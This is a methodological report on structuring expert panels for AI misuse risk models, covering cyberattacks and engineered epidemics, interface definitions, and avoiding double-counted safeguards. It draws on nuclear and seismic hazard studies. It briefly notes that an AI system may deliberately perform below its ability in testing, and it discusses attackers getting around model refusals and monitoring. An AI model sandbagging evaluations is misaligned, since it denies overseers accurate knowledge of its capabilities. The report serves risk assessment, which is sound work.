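No one group could forecast all of this, so the plan divides the model into parts such as the economy, farming, food supply and household income. Where possible, the panels mirror bodies that already make such forecasts, such as the Treasury and the Office for Budget Responsibility for the economy. Each panel passes on only the few numbers that the next one needs. The panel on household income forecasts how many children will be entitled to free school meals and states how uncertain that number is. The education panel uses this forecast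 to predict the share of pupils who pass at least five of the exams that English pupils take at 16, including English and mathematics.

This panel has to deliver a variance as well as an average, because the council prefers to avoid risk. If the predicted pass rate has a normal distribution, the council should choose the policy with the highest value of

E[Y] − ½ c Var(Y)

where c measures how strongly it dislikes risk. Suppose c is 0.1. A policy with an expected pass rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points scores 60 − 0.05 × 16, or 59.2. A policy with an expected pass rate of 61% and a standard deviation of 8 points scores 61 − 0.05 × 64, or 57.8. The council should choose the first policy, even though its average is lower.

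The independence condition was harder to meet. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. If two panels each make their own assumptions about floods, their answers may contradict each other. The solution is to make flood risk a separate variable, give it to one panel, and have the others use that panel's probability distribution as an input.

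Experts may also disagree about whether one part of the system affects another. In that case, Barons and colleagues include the link at first, unless the experts agree that its effect is weak. As the model develops, they test how much the link changes the results.

The system shows that a team can arrange a real policy problem to fit the theory, but it is weaker evidence that its forecasts are accurate. In 2015, Smith and colleagues had prototype models for about 40% of the food categories they planned to cover, and Barons and colleagues describe the 2020 version as a proof of concept.

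### Hidden dependence between panels

In an AI risk model, the capability of the AI system plays the same role as flooding. Suppose one panel estimates the number of attacks attempted in a year and another estimates the share that succeed. Everyone agrees that AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and what would follow in each case:

| AI capability | Chance | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
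|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Weak | 50% | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Average | | 55 | 5.5% | 5.05 |

If the team asks each panel only for its average, it gets 55 attempts and a 5.5% success rate. Multiplying them gives about 3.0 successful attacks, 40% below the true average of 5.05. Neither panel has made a mistake. The team has left out the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. With N for the number of attempts and P for the success rate:

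E[N × P] = E[N] × E[P] + Cov(N, P) = 3.025 + 2.025 = 5.05

Asking the panels for their full distributions would not help. The first panel would report that 10 and 100 attempts are equally likely, and the second would say the same of success rates of 1% and 10%. A simulation that draws the two values independently would produce four equally likely combinations, with 10, 1, 1 and 0.1 successful attacks. The average would still be about 3.0, and the simulation would give a 25% chance of 10 successful attacks, when the true chance is 50%.

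The error grows with the number of panels. Suppose a third panel estimates the share of successful attacks that cause serious damage as 50% if AI is strong and 5% if it is weak. The true average is 2.5 damaging attacks a year, but the product of the three panels' averages is 0.83.

SaferAI's sampling rule doesn't remove this error by itself. It preserves the link between attempts and success when one expert believes that AI is strong and another that it is weak. But if every expert considers strong and weak AI equally likely and gives ranges that cover both, drawing each node's value independently within those ranges still breaks the link.

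The team can repair the error by making AI capability an interface variable. One panel estimates the chance that AI is strong. The other panels take the level as given and answer once for each level, and the team multiplies their answers within each level before averaging:

0.5 × (100 × 10%) + 0.5 × (10 × 1%) = 5.05

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate most values at about five levels of AI capability. They define each level by the hardest benchmark task that the AI system can solve, but they choose the benchmark separately for each parameter. The third level for one parameter may therefore describe a different system from the third level for another. Separate panels need a common definition of each level even more than a single panel does, because they don't discuss the whole model together.

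Conditioning on capability also leaves out part of the link between attempts and success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attack if attacks are more likely to succeed, and that their model doesn't include this. Suppose that with strong AI, the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and that attackers make 50 attempts in the first case and 150 in the second. The averages are still 100 attempts and 10%, which multiply to 10 successful attacks, but the true average is 12.5. To include this effect, the team can ask the panel on attackers to estimate the number of attempts at several assumed success rates, as with Righetti's R, and then use the estimate that matches the rate in each simulation run.

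Errors in AI testing can affect every panel at once. Testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such errors, if included in a model, would matter more than any other parameter.

A team can look for other shared causes by asking each panel which facts outside its field would change its answer most, then comparing the lists. Attackers' skill is likely to appear on several lists, because it affects many steps of an attack. If the team can't identify the cause but still expects two nodes to move together, it can use a copula, a function that links two distributions without changing either one. Murray and colleagues mention copulas but don't use them in their cyber models, to keep the models simple.

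### Choosing between the designs

A team should use a single panel if it can find enough experts who can give specific reasons for their answer to every node and who have time for the whole model. It can check whether experts can give such reasons by including a few false baseline values, as Murray and colleagues did with their reviewer. A team is more likely to find suitable experts in cybersecurity than in biology. Even with a single panel, the team should ask for answers at stated levels of AI capability and keep each expert's answers together in the simulation.

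If there are too few such people, the team should use separate panels, but it doesn't have to separate every node. For each pair of nodes, the team can ask what might cause both to be higher or lower than expected. If it can describe that cause in a few levels, as with AI capability, it can give the nodes to different panels and have each panel answer for every level. If the cause is hard to define, the nodes should go to the same panel, provided its members know enough about both.

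In Righetti's model, for example, how many people attempt an attack and how long they keep trying both depend on how determined attackers are. Nobody has a good scale for determination, so one panel of terrorism researchers should estimate both quantities. A separate panel of virologists can estimate the difficulty of the laboratory work.

If the team is still unsure whether a link between two panels matters, it can run the simulation twice, first drawing the two panels' values independently and then always pairing high values with high and low with low. If both runs would lead to the same decision, the team can leave the link out. If not, it should add the missing interface variable or assign both nodes to one panel before relying on the result.

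## Defining what one panel hands to the next

When a model has separate panels, each interface variable has to mean the same thing to the panel that estimates it and the panel that uses it. The fields that contribute to an AI risk model use many of the same everyday words in different ways, and experts rarely think to define words they have used for years.

### One word, several quantities

The table gives four examples, with the meaning that each kind of panel is likely to assume.

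| Word | Machine learning panel | Security or biology panel |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Someone with no training in the subject | In biology, a new graduate student with a relevant degree; in security, someone who can run other people's tools but not write their own |
| Access to the model | Unlimited use of a test version, perhaps with its refusals switched off and specialists writing the prompts | An ordinary account on a public chatbot, which may refuse requests and which the developer can close |
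| Success | A correct answer to a test task, perhaps the best of several tries | In security, the attacker gets the money or data; in biology, the attacker makes a working virus, or an epidemic follows |
| Attack | A prompt that tries to make an AI system break its rules | An operation against a victim, from preparation to harm |

Even within one study, "novice" can cover very different people. Righetti describes non-expert attackers as people with no more than an undergraduate degree, but within that group his summary table gives science graduates a baseline laboratory success rate of 1% and people with no science degree a rate of 0.1%. If a panel hands over one of these figures for "novices", it could be wrong by a factor of ten for the people the next panel has in mind.

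What counts as success depends on how many tries are allowed. An AI system that solves a task on 10% of independent tries has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. A machine learning panel could report either number. The 10% figure fits an attacker who would be caught after one failure, while the 65% figure may fit one who can practise in private.

The difference can be even larger for "attack". Suppose 20 criminal groups each send one fraudulent email a year to the same list of 1,000 companies, and 1% of the emails succeed. If one panel counts each mailing as an attack and the next panel gives the success rate per email, the model predicts 20 × 1%, or 0.2 successful attacks a year. The correct number is 20 × 1,000 × 1%, or 200.

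### A mismatch in numbers

Suppose a machine learning panel estimates that 10% of science graduates would finish a set of laboratory tasks with AI help, supervision and materials supplied by the organisers. A security panel receives this as "10% success" and assumes that 10% of graduates could do the whole job unaided. It then estimates how many of them would get past the police.

Suppose only one in five of the people who finish the supervised tasks could do the whole job alone, and nobody else could. The right figure is then 2%. Out of 1,000 graduates, the security panel should start with 20 capable people, but it starts with 100. This makes the final risk five times too high, even if the panel is exactly right about the police.

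The modelling team can correct this by adding a node for the share of those finishing the supervised tasks who could also do the whole job alone. Laboratory instructors who have watched students start to work independently may be able to estimate it. But the team has to tell the security panel about the new node. If the panel has already made the same correction itself, reducing 10% to 2%, the node will reduce it again to 0.4%, and the final risk will be five times too low.

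### The clarity test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard devised the clarity test to check whether a definition is precise enough. A definition passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future could say whether the event happened without interpreting the definition or asking what any of its words mean.

"A novice successfully attacks a company with help from AI" fails the clairvoyant test. Suppose a student with two years of programming classes asks a chatbot to translate one email, gets into a company's network and leaves without taking anything. The clairvoyant knows all this but still can't say whether the event happened, because the description doesn't specify whether the student is a novice, whether one translation counts as help or whether getting in counts as success.

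A better version would be: "A person who has never broken into a network uses a named AI system for at least one step of an operation against a company, and copies or encrypts the company's files within 90 days of starting." Some of these details are arbitrary, and a team could reasonably choose 60 days instead, as long as all the panels use the same definition.

Many nodes in a risk model describe what people *could* do, which is harder to define because most of them will never try. A clairvoyant who knows only what happens can't say what share of graduates could complete a task. The team can make the question definite by describing an imaginary trial and asking how many of 1,000 randomly chosen graduates would complete the task if they worked on it for twelve months under stated conditions.

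A definition can pass the clarity test and still describe the wrong variable. An AI system's score on a published benchmark is clearly defined, but a panel of police officers could learn almost nothing from it about the people they would have to catch. The receiving panel should therefore help choose the variable before anyone refines its wording.

### A sheet for each interface variable

The team can record each definition on an interface sheet, a page that both panels agree on before either gives a number. It should cover at least the population, time, resources, assumed safeguards and unit. The illustrative sheet below is for the AI-assisted laboratory stage of Righetti's model and follows his definitions where he gives them.

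| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The person makes an infectious sample of a known influenza virus, whether or not it could cause an epidemic |
| Population | People with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, no doctorate in laboratory biology, and enough money for the equipment |
| Time | Twelve months of work, with separate answers for three and six months |
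| Resources | A working laboratory and all necessary materials, but no supervisor; unlimited use of an AI system of stated capability |
| Safeguards assumed | None: the AI system answers every question, suppliers fill every order and the police do not intervene |
| Unit | Number of people who succeed out of every 1,000 who start and keep working for the stated time |
| Estimated by | Panel of virologists and AI testers |
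| Handed to | Panel on suppliers and policing, which considers only the people who succeed |

Even "enough money" needs a figure. Righetti cites estimates of $10,000 to $100,000 for the equipment, and far fewer people can spend $100,000 than $10,000. The entry on safeguards also determines which obstacles the other panels still have to count.

The last row matters because the people who succeed are not typical of the people who start. In Righetti's model, O applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. In one rough calculation, he assumes four independent obstacles, each stopping 30% of people, so about 24% get past all of them. But he argues that people who can master difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than the average plotter, and his summary value of O for biology PhDs is 67%. A policing panel that doesn't know about this condition could easily estimate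 O for the average plotter instead.

The sheet should also name a single owner for any outside quantity that both panels need, as with flood risk in the food security system. Smith and colleagues give oil prices and the weather as other examples.

### Reading the definition back

Experts can sign a sheet without having understood it, so the team should ask the receiving panel to read the definition back. The procedure has four steps:

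1. Members of the receiving panel explain the variable in their own words, without looking at the sheet, and describe one person or event that counts and one that narrowly fails to count.
2. The sending panel corrects the explanation.
3. The team gives both panels the same ten or so borderline cases, and each panel decides separately which ones count.
4. The panels discuss any case on which they disagree, the team rewords the sheet, and only then do the panels give their estimates.

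One borderline case for the sheet above might be a graduate who succeeds after a friend with a doctorate explains a mistake. A virologist may see the friend as a colleague giving ordinary advice, while a security expert may see a second member of the plot. Whether the friend counts as a member could change the estimate considerably, and neither panel is likely to raise the question unprompted.

Righetti's summary table mistakenly labels O as the share of attackers who fail. A read-back would probably have caught the mistake, because anyone describing a person included in the 67% would have had to decide whether that person got away or got caught.

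### Plant damage states

Nuclear engineers have handed results from one specialist group to another for decades. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the summary report of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1150 study, assesses five American power plants. It analyzes each plant in four stages, which cover how often accidents damage the reactor core, how these accidents develop, how much radioactive material they release, and what harm that material does.

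The first stage produces far too many accident sequences for the second to analyse one by one, but a single total would hide differences that matter later, such as whether the plant still has electricity. Engineers therefore group the sequences into plant damage states. Two sequences belong to the same state if they leave the plant in a similar condition when core damage begins, even if they started differently. The condition includes the pressure in the reactor and whether the emergency cooling works. Each state, with its frequency, becomes a starting point for the second stage.

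The same method would help with the earlier example of criminals who break into a company's network. A stolen password gives them narrow access, and a rare software flaw gives them wide access. Suppose half of all attackers use each method. For every 100 attempts, the first panel would hand over two states:

| State of the intruder | Number who get in | Share who reach the payment system | Number who reach it |
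|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 50 × 80% = 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Wide access | 50 × 10% = 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Total | 45 | | 8 |

If the first panel reported only that 45% of attempts get in, the second would have to guess what kind of access the intruders have. Its estimate for the whole attack would be 36% if it assumed wide access and 4.5% if it assumed narrow access, while the true figure is 8%.

The receiving panel should choose the categories, because it knows which differences affect its answer. It might want to know whether an intruder has access to a network, whether the defenders have noticed the intruder, and whether the intruder still has AI help. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight states, and each further condition doubles the number. The team can merge any two states for which the receiving panel would give nearly the same probability.

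### The hazard input document

Earthquake studies for nuclear plants divide the work between two teams. The source team estimates where and how often earthquakes will happen and how large they will be. The ground-motion team estimates how strongly an earthquake of a given size at a given distance will shake the site. A hazard analyst combines their models to calculate how often shaking at the site will exceed any given level.

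In the 1980s, two major seismic hazard studies of the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. Their sponsors later asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The current version of its procedure is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

Under this procedure, the teams send their models to the analyst in a hazard input document. It contains every alternative model and value a team has included, the weight the team gives to each, and data files such as maps of the earthquake sources. It leaves out the reasons for these choices, which the analyst doesn't need for the calculation. The document must be complete enough that the analyst never has to interpret an ambiguous instruction. Team members confirm that it is accurate before it goes to the analyst,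 and outsiders can later use it to check the calculation.

The document links each team to the analyst, but the two teams must also agree with each other. Almost all modern ground-motion equations use moment magnitude, so the source team has to state its earthquake rates on that scale. Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so if the two teams' scales differed by 0.3 units, the rate would be wrong by a factor of two. Ground-motion equations also tend to measure distance from the whole length of fault that breaks, so the source team must describe the depth and angle of faults, even in areas where it would otherwise estimate only the rate of earthquakes.

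Uncertainty can also be counted twice. Some ground-motion equations already include the variation in shaking between sites. If an engineer using one of these equations then adds the uncertainty about the soil at one site, the result counts part of that variation twice. This resembles the security panel and the modelling team each reducing the 10% figure for the same reason.

Larger earthquake studies give one person, the project technical integrator, responsibility for keeping the two sides consistent from the start. A modelling team for AI risk could do the same, since each panel may otherwise assume that an error at a boundary is the other's problem. The guidelines describe the hazard input document as effective, a judgement based on experience across many projects rather than on a comparison with studies that did without one.

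### Checks that expose a mismatch

Even after a read-back, panels may come to interpret the definition differently as they work. The team can ask three kinds of question to reveal this without explaining what it is looking for.

**Compare the parts with the whole.** According to the law of total probability, the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances in each state, weighted by how common the states are. In the network example, 40 of the 45 intruders have narrow access and 5 have wide access:

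P(reaches payment system) = (40/45 × 10%) + (5/45 × 80%) = 18%

Suppose the second panel accepts the 10% and 80%, but says that 45% of all intruders reach the payment system. If w is the share with wide access, then 10% + 70% × w must equal 45%, so w is 50%. The second panel is picturing wide access for half the intruders, when the first panel meant one in nine, so the team knows to discuss that difference. No mixture of the two states could give an overall answer below 10% or above 80%.

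**Ask in both directions.** For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require that:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

In the earlier example of plots that suppliers may report, the police discover 31 of every 100 plots: 24 that suppliers reported and 7 that they didn't. So suppliers reported 24 of the 31 discovered plots, or 77%.

Suppose police officers say the true share is about 40%. The suppliers may be counting every suspicious order they flag internally, while the police count only formal reports that reach them. The officers' answer also deserves some weight, because they see discovered plots in their work and may never learn about the others. But people often confuse the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A, so the team should ask for counts ("of 100 plots you discovered, how many had a supplier reported?") and for reasons before it changes a definition.

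The team can check for misunderstandings by asking both panels the same question, such as how many of 1,000 graduates would complete the whole job alone. In the laboratory example, the machine learning panel would say 20 and the security panel 100, and the difference would reveal the misunderstanding. The model should still use only the answer from the panel that owns the question, because the other panel may know little about the subject. The team can also ask one panel how many people would succeed and, later, how many would fail. If the answers don't add up to roughly 1,000, someone has probably misread the question.

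Small differences are normal, because people rarely give the same answer twice. A gap deserves attention if it is wider than the ranges the experts gave, or large enough to change a decision. Even when the answers agree, the panels may misunderstand the attack in the same way, so the team should also compare the panels' reasons.

### Tying a definition to a trial

One way to define a capability precisely is by the result of a test, as Righetti does for three capabilities. In the first test, a laboratory trial, AI has to raise graduates' success by ten percentage points within three months. In the second, a panel of judges that the US national security community would appoint has to give an average score of 7 out of 9 to plans that graduates write in two weeks. The third, for finding a virus, requires most members of a similar panel to think that a design from a team of experts is likely to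 be comparable to COVID-19.

These definitions are much clearer than "AI helps novices", and people who disagree about the risk can still agree on whether a system has crossed a threshold. But the definitions leave several gaps between the test result and the node. Even the size of the effect can be misread. In his introduction, Righetti writes of AI enabling "10% more" graduates to succeed, which could mean an increase from 1% to 1.1%, but his model uses an increase from 1% to 11%.

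The difference in duration is a bigger problem. The trial lasts three months, but L covers everyone who makes a serious attempt, which Righetti roughly defines as at least a month of effort. He estimates that only 32% of them would keep going for three months. If the trial's participants all stay to the end, and AI adds ten percentage points only for attackers who would last that long, L rises by 3.2 points to 4.2%. With his other values at baseline, the annual chance of an epidemic would then be about 0.30%, compared with 0.57% if L rises to 11%.

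The true effect could also be larger than 3.2 points. AI might speed up the work enough for people to succeed before they would have given up, or it might help those who persist for a year by more than ten points. The modelling team can't determine this from a trial that reports only how many people succeeded by the end. If the organisers also record when each participant succeeds, the team can combine the results with the estimates of how long attackers keep trying.

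The threshold for laboratory work also refers only to "frontier AI systems", without specifying whether participants use the public version, which refuses some requests, or a version without refusals. Righetti's example for the virus threshold is a chance above 33% that each infected person would infect more than one other on average. That is a lower standard than "likely", and a disease could meet it while spreading much less easily than COVID-19.

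The planning test is the least direct measure of the node it is supposed to inform, because judges score a written plan, whereas O is the share of capable attackers who get past real obstacles. Righetti assumes that a system that passes makes obtaining materials, the hardest part of this stage, "easy" rather than "medium", but he leaves O unchanged. Another modeller could accept the same test result and double O. To link plan scores to O, the team could show the policing panel several scored plans and ask, for each one, how many of 100 people who had already succeeded in the laboratory would get past the obstacles if they followed it.

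## Counting each safeguard exactly once

Two panels can agree on the variable that passes between them and still disagree, without knowing it, about which of them has accounted for a safeguard. Suppose the companies that make synthetic genes screen their customers and orders, and this gene synthesis screening stops 60% of attackers. The model should then multiply the risk by 0.4. If both panels lower their estimates because of screening, the model multiplies by 0.4 twice, which gives 0.16. If each panel leaves screening to the other, the model doesn't reduce the risk at all. Omitting screening gives a risk 6.25 times as high as counting it twice, even if both panels are right about how well screening works.

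The gap grows quickly for better safeguards. If s is the share of attackers that a safeguard stops, the multipliers are:

| Treatment | Multiplier | s = 60% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once | 1 − s | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Counted twice | (1 − s)² | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Left out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose screening and the police each stop 60% of attackers, and the model counts the police twice and leaves out screening. Its estimate that 16% of attackers get through is correct, but a government that used the model to decide whether to pay for screening would conclude that screening does nothing.

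### Safeguards already in the baseline

Double counting often starts with historical data, because the police and companies' security staff were already at work when the recorded events happened. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline largely from statistics for roughly the previous two or three years. Success rates from that period already reflect the defences in place at the time. If a panel multiplies those rates by the share of attacks that the same defences let through, it counts the defences twice.

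Only a change in the safeguard should alter the baseline. If the safeguard stopped a share s₀ of attackers when the data were collected and stops s₁ now, the team should multiply by

(1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀)

For screening that improves from 60% to 80%, the multiplier is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. Multiplying by 0.2 would understate the risk by a factor of 2.5. The formula also works when AI weakens a safeguard. If screening stops only 30% of attackers who have AI help, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75.

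Righetti warns that terrorism databases may leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned. For the poison ricin, he counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts he consulted felt strongly that the true rate was above 10 a year. Police work may explain only part of that gap. Suppose the police quietly stop six of every ten plots, so that the records show four. A team that takes four as the number of attempts and multiplies by 0.4 to account for the police counts their work twice, and will expect 1.6 plots to get past them when the true number is four. The panel on attackers therefore has to say whether its rate includes plots that the police stopped early.

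### What "caught or stopped" includes

O, which Righetti's summary table mislabels as the share of attackers "caught or stopped", covers four obstacles:

| Obstacle | Difficulty for the attacker, in his judgement | Who or what stops the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining controlled genetic material | Medium | Screening by suppliers |
| Setting up a sterile laboratory | Low | Practical difficulty |
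| Avoiding the police | Low to medium | Police detection |
| Releasing the virus | Low to medium | Practical difficulty |

If a team splits O between a panel on suppliers and a panel on policing, nobody estimates the second and fourth obstacles. L can't cover them, because it starts from a working laboratory and ends when the attacker has made the virus. If each obstacle stops 30% of people, as in Righetti's rough calculation, leaving out two makes the estimated risk about twice as high as it should be (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2.04). The team needs separate nodes for these two obstacles, which virologists could probably estimate.

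Some evidence about O also reflects failures that belong to L. For example, only about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe kill anyone, but Righetti points out that some of the others may have failed for technical reasons rather than bad planning. L already covers technical failures, so using 25% as the value of O would count them twice. He therefore treats the figure as a rough lower bound.

The public health response is part of E, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Righetti's 80% chance that an outbreak takes off already allows for countermeasures such as quarantine. Respondents to the survey he draws on were also meant to allow for public health measures when judging whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, though many seemed unsure whether to do so. A team that took its first factor from answers that allowed for these measures, then multiplied by 80%, would count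 quarantine twice. Righetti gave the survey little weight for this parameter, partly because respondents disagreed so much.

The estimate of D can rightly account for quarantine too, since quarantine may stop some outbreaks early and reduce deaths in others. The team avoids double counting if the epidemiologists estimate D only for outbreaks that have already become epidemics.

### The safeguard register

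A safeguard register is a table of every safeguard in the model. It shows the node where each safeguard is counted, the state assumed for it at every other node, and whether the historical baseline already reflects it. The safeguards entry on each interface sheet comes from this register. The version below is for Righetti's model, with one node added for access to AI.

| Safeguard | Node that owns it | State that other nodes assume | Already in the baseline? |
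|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | New node: share of attackers who get the AI help they seek | The AI system answers every question | No |
| Account monitoring by the developer | The same new node | The developer closes no accounts | No |
| Gene synthesis screening | O, suppliers' part | Suppliers fill every order | Yes, in O, as voluntary screening |
| Police detection | O, policing part | The police stop nobody | Yes, in O, and perhaps also in R |
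| Public health response | E for whether an outbreak takes off; D for deaths after that | It has no effect before the release | Yes, in E and in the death tolls behind D |

Each entry should have a date. Righetti describes companies screening orders voluntarily. In 2024, the US government announced stricter standards but planned to enforce them through conditions on federal research money, which paid for only about 61% of biological and biomedical research. If the rules have changed since the estimate, the team should apply the ratio above instead of adding a second discount for screening.

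The laboratory panel can assume that the police stop nobody, but R needs an exception because more people might attempt mass murder if there were no police. The panel on attackers should therefore assume that potential attackers expect the police to act as they do today. It should also count every attempt, including those the police later stop, so that deterrence is counted only in R and detection only in O.

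Two safeguards may also stop the same plot. Kane and Parker, whom Righetti cites, found that some gene synthesis companies only reject suspicious orders, while others also report them to the police. Suppose screening blocks 60 of 100 plots, and the police arrest 40 of those 60 plotters because suppliers reported them. The police also find 4 of the 40 plots that screening missed, without help from suppliers. They can truthfully say that they stop 44% of plots, but combining this with the 60% gives 0.4 × 0.56, so the model predicts that 22% get through when 36% actually do. The register should count only the share of plots missed by screening that the police stop, which is 4 out of 40, or 10%. This gives 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

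### Safeguards that only reduce uplift

The cyber study by Murray and colleagues assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities. They might get around the safeguards of a closed model, or modify an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This assumption removes refusals and account monitoring from the whole risk model, so no panel can count them twice. It also means the results can't show how much a developer's safeguards reduce risk.

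A team that wants to include these safeguards shouldn't multiply the whole risk by the share of attackers who get past them. A criminal who can't get help from a chatbot can still attack without it. If a is the share of attackers who get AI help, the formula is:

Risk = baseline + a × (risk with full access − baseline)

In the earlier example of criminals who break into a company's network, the expected loss was $6 million a year without AI and $9 million with it. If refusals and monitoring leave 40% of the criminals with AI help, the expected loss is $6 million plus 40% of the $3 million that AI adds, or $7.2 million. Multiplying the full $9 million by 0.4 would give $3.6 million, which is less than the expected loss without AI. The formula assumes that criminals who get AI help are no more skilled than the others, and that those who don't get it attack as often and as successfully as before.

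### Defences that work at every step

A company's defenders can catch an intruder at almost any stage, but MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has a separate tactic called Defense Evasion. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave this tactic out of a model, or set its success rate to 100%, because the success rates of the other tactics already reflect the chance of detection.

Suppose an attack has three steps, each of which would succeed 80% of the time if nobody were watching, and defenders stop 10% of those successes at each step. Experts who know defended networks will say that each step succeeds 72% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 37% of the time (0.72³). Adding a separate node for evasion, with a success rate of 73% (0.9³), would count the defenders twice and lower this to 27%.

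The team could instead keep the evasion node and ask experts to estimate the other success rates as if there were no defenders. The result is also 37% (0.8³ × 0.9³). This makes the effect of better detection easier to calculate, but the experts have to imagine an undefended network, which few of them will have seen. If most of the data come from real incidents, setting the evasion node to 100% is probably safer.

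### Independent layers and common causes

Chemical engineers can estimate the risk of an accident with a method called layer of protection analysis. They start with the frequency of the event that could cause the accident, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it could prevent the accident by itself. It must also work regardless of what started the accident and whether other layers have failed, and the engineers must be able to audit it.

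Suppose a temperature control fails once every ten years. An alarm, including the operator's response to it, fails 10% of the time, and a relief valve fails 1% of the time. The expected frequency of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm relies on the same sensor as the temperature control, and a fault in that sensor starts the accident, the alarm can't be counted as a safeguard, and the expected frequency rises to once in 1,000 years.

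Model refusals and account monitoring could turn out not to be independent. If both use the same software to recognise dangerous requests, a request that the software misses will get an answer and won't trigger an account review. The team should then count them as one layer. Gene synthesis screening is more independent of both, because different companies run it and they examine orders rather than conversations.

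Many safeguards are only partly independent. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of two similar safeguards fails with probability q, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, both safeguards fail about 0.11% of the time. Treating their failures as fully independent would give 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of about eleven.

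Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but this is harder for AI safeguards because attackers can look for a shared weakness. Suppose 20% of attackers use an open-weight model, which puts them beyond the developer's reach. Refusals and monitoring each stop 90% of the other attackers, independently. The share of attackers who get AI help is then 20% + 80% × 1%, or about 21%. But if separate panels estimate each safeguard's effect on all attackers, each panel will estimate that its safeguard stops 72% and lets 28% through. Multiplying 28% by 28% gives about 8%. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower the calculated share to about 2%, while the true share would stay above 20%.

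As with AI capability, the solution is to make the attacker's choice of AI system an interface variable. Attackers' skill may need the same treatment, since someone who can get past a supplier's checks may also be better at avoiding the police. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues raise a related concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Simple ways of combining a safety case's probabilities often assume, without good reason, that its arguments are independent.

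### PEGASOS and the ground under a power plant

Swiss earthquake specialists had to keep two expert groups from both counting the same uncertainty. Between 2000 and 2004, the PEGASOS study estimated the earthquake hazard at four Swiss nuclear plants, according to the nuclear industry body swissnuclear (2024). It had the usual parts on earthquake sources and ground motion, plus a third on site response, or how the ground at each plant changes the shaking. Renault (2011) recalls in *PEGASOS Refinement Project* that these parts ran in parallel, which made some of the interfaces between them difficult.

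The ground-motion equations already include the variation between sites, which overlapped with the site-response experts' uncertainty about the ground at one plant. The equations are based on recordings from many measuring stations, and a station on soft soil may shake more than predicted in every earthquake. But the ground under a single plant stays the same from one earthquake to the next.

The remedy is to split the variation into three parts:

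σ² = τ² + φ_S2S² + φ_SS²

Here σ is the total standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale. τ measures differences between earthquakes, φ_S2S measures lasting differences between stations, and φ_SS measures the variation that remains at a single station. A "single-station" model leaves out φ_S2S because the site-response experts are responsible for it.

The refinement project, which began in 2008, adopted this approach. Swissnuclear's *PRP Report Vol.4* (2024) gives a τ of 0.357 at most frequencies in the central version of the model and a φ_SS of 0.456 in the simplest version. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.58. If lasting differences between stations had a standard deviation of 0.35, including them would raise the total to 0.68. The chance that shaking exceeds five times the median prediction would then rise from 0.27% in the single-station model to about 0.87%, even before the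 site-response experts add their own uncertainty.

These rare, strong shakes matter most for nuclear plants. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues note in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis* that even small reductions in σ can markedly change the estimated hazard at such low frequencies. There is also good evidence that the reduction is real. *Toward New Single-Station Sigma Models* presents values for more than 600 stations in seven countries and regions, whose average is lower than the conventional standard deviation. According to swissnuclear, the values from individual regions mostly agree well with the Swiss data, which supports using them in Switzerland.

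But a team can leave out the differences between stations only if somebody else estimates the effect of the ground at the plant and how uncertain it is. Otherwise that uncertainty goes from being counted twice to not being counted at all. New soil measurements at the Swiss plants used different techniques, which led to significantly different models. Renault tentatively concluded that uncertainty about the sites had increased. The new measurements therefore widened one group's range, although the single-station method narrowed another's.

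The project also held workshops on the interfaces between groups to avoid double counting. A similar problem arose within the ground-motion group, which estimated vertical shaking by multiplying horizontal shaking by a ratio. The horizontal estimates already covered a wide range, and swissnuclear explains that multiplying them by the full range of possible ratios would have overstated the total uncertainty. The experts therefore used only a few models for the ratio.

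The single-station method would also suit a cyber model in which one panel estimates how often attacks succeed across many companies and another assesses one company's defences. The first panel's range will be wide partly because some companies are much better defended than others. The team should ask that panel for a separate range at each level of defence, then use the one that matches the second panel's assessment.

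## How well domain scientists judge AI systems

A biologist who estimates uplift has to judge an AI system as well as the biology, even when the question is well defined. In recent surveys, specialists expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

### A test that AI passed years early

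The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The specialists came from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks, a biology research consortium, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

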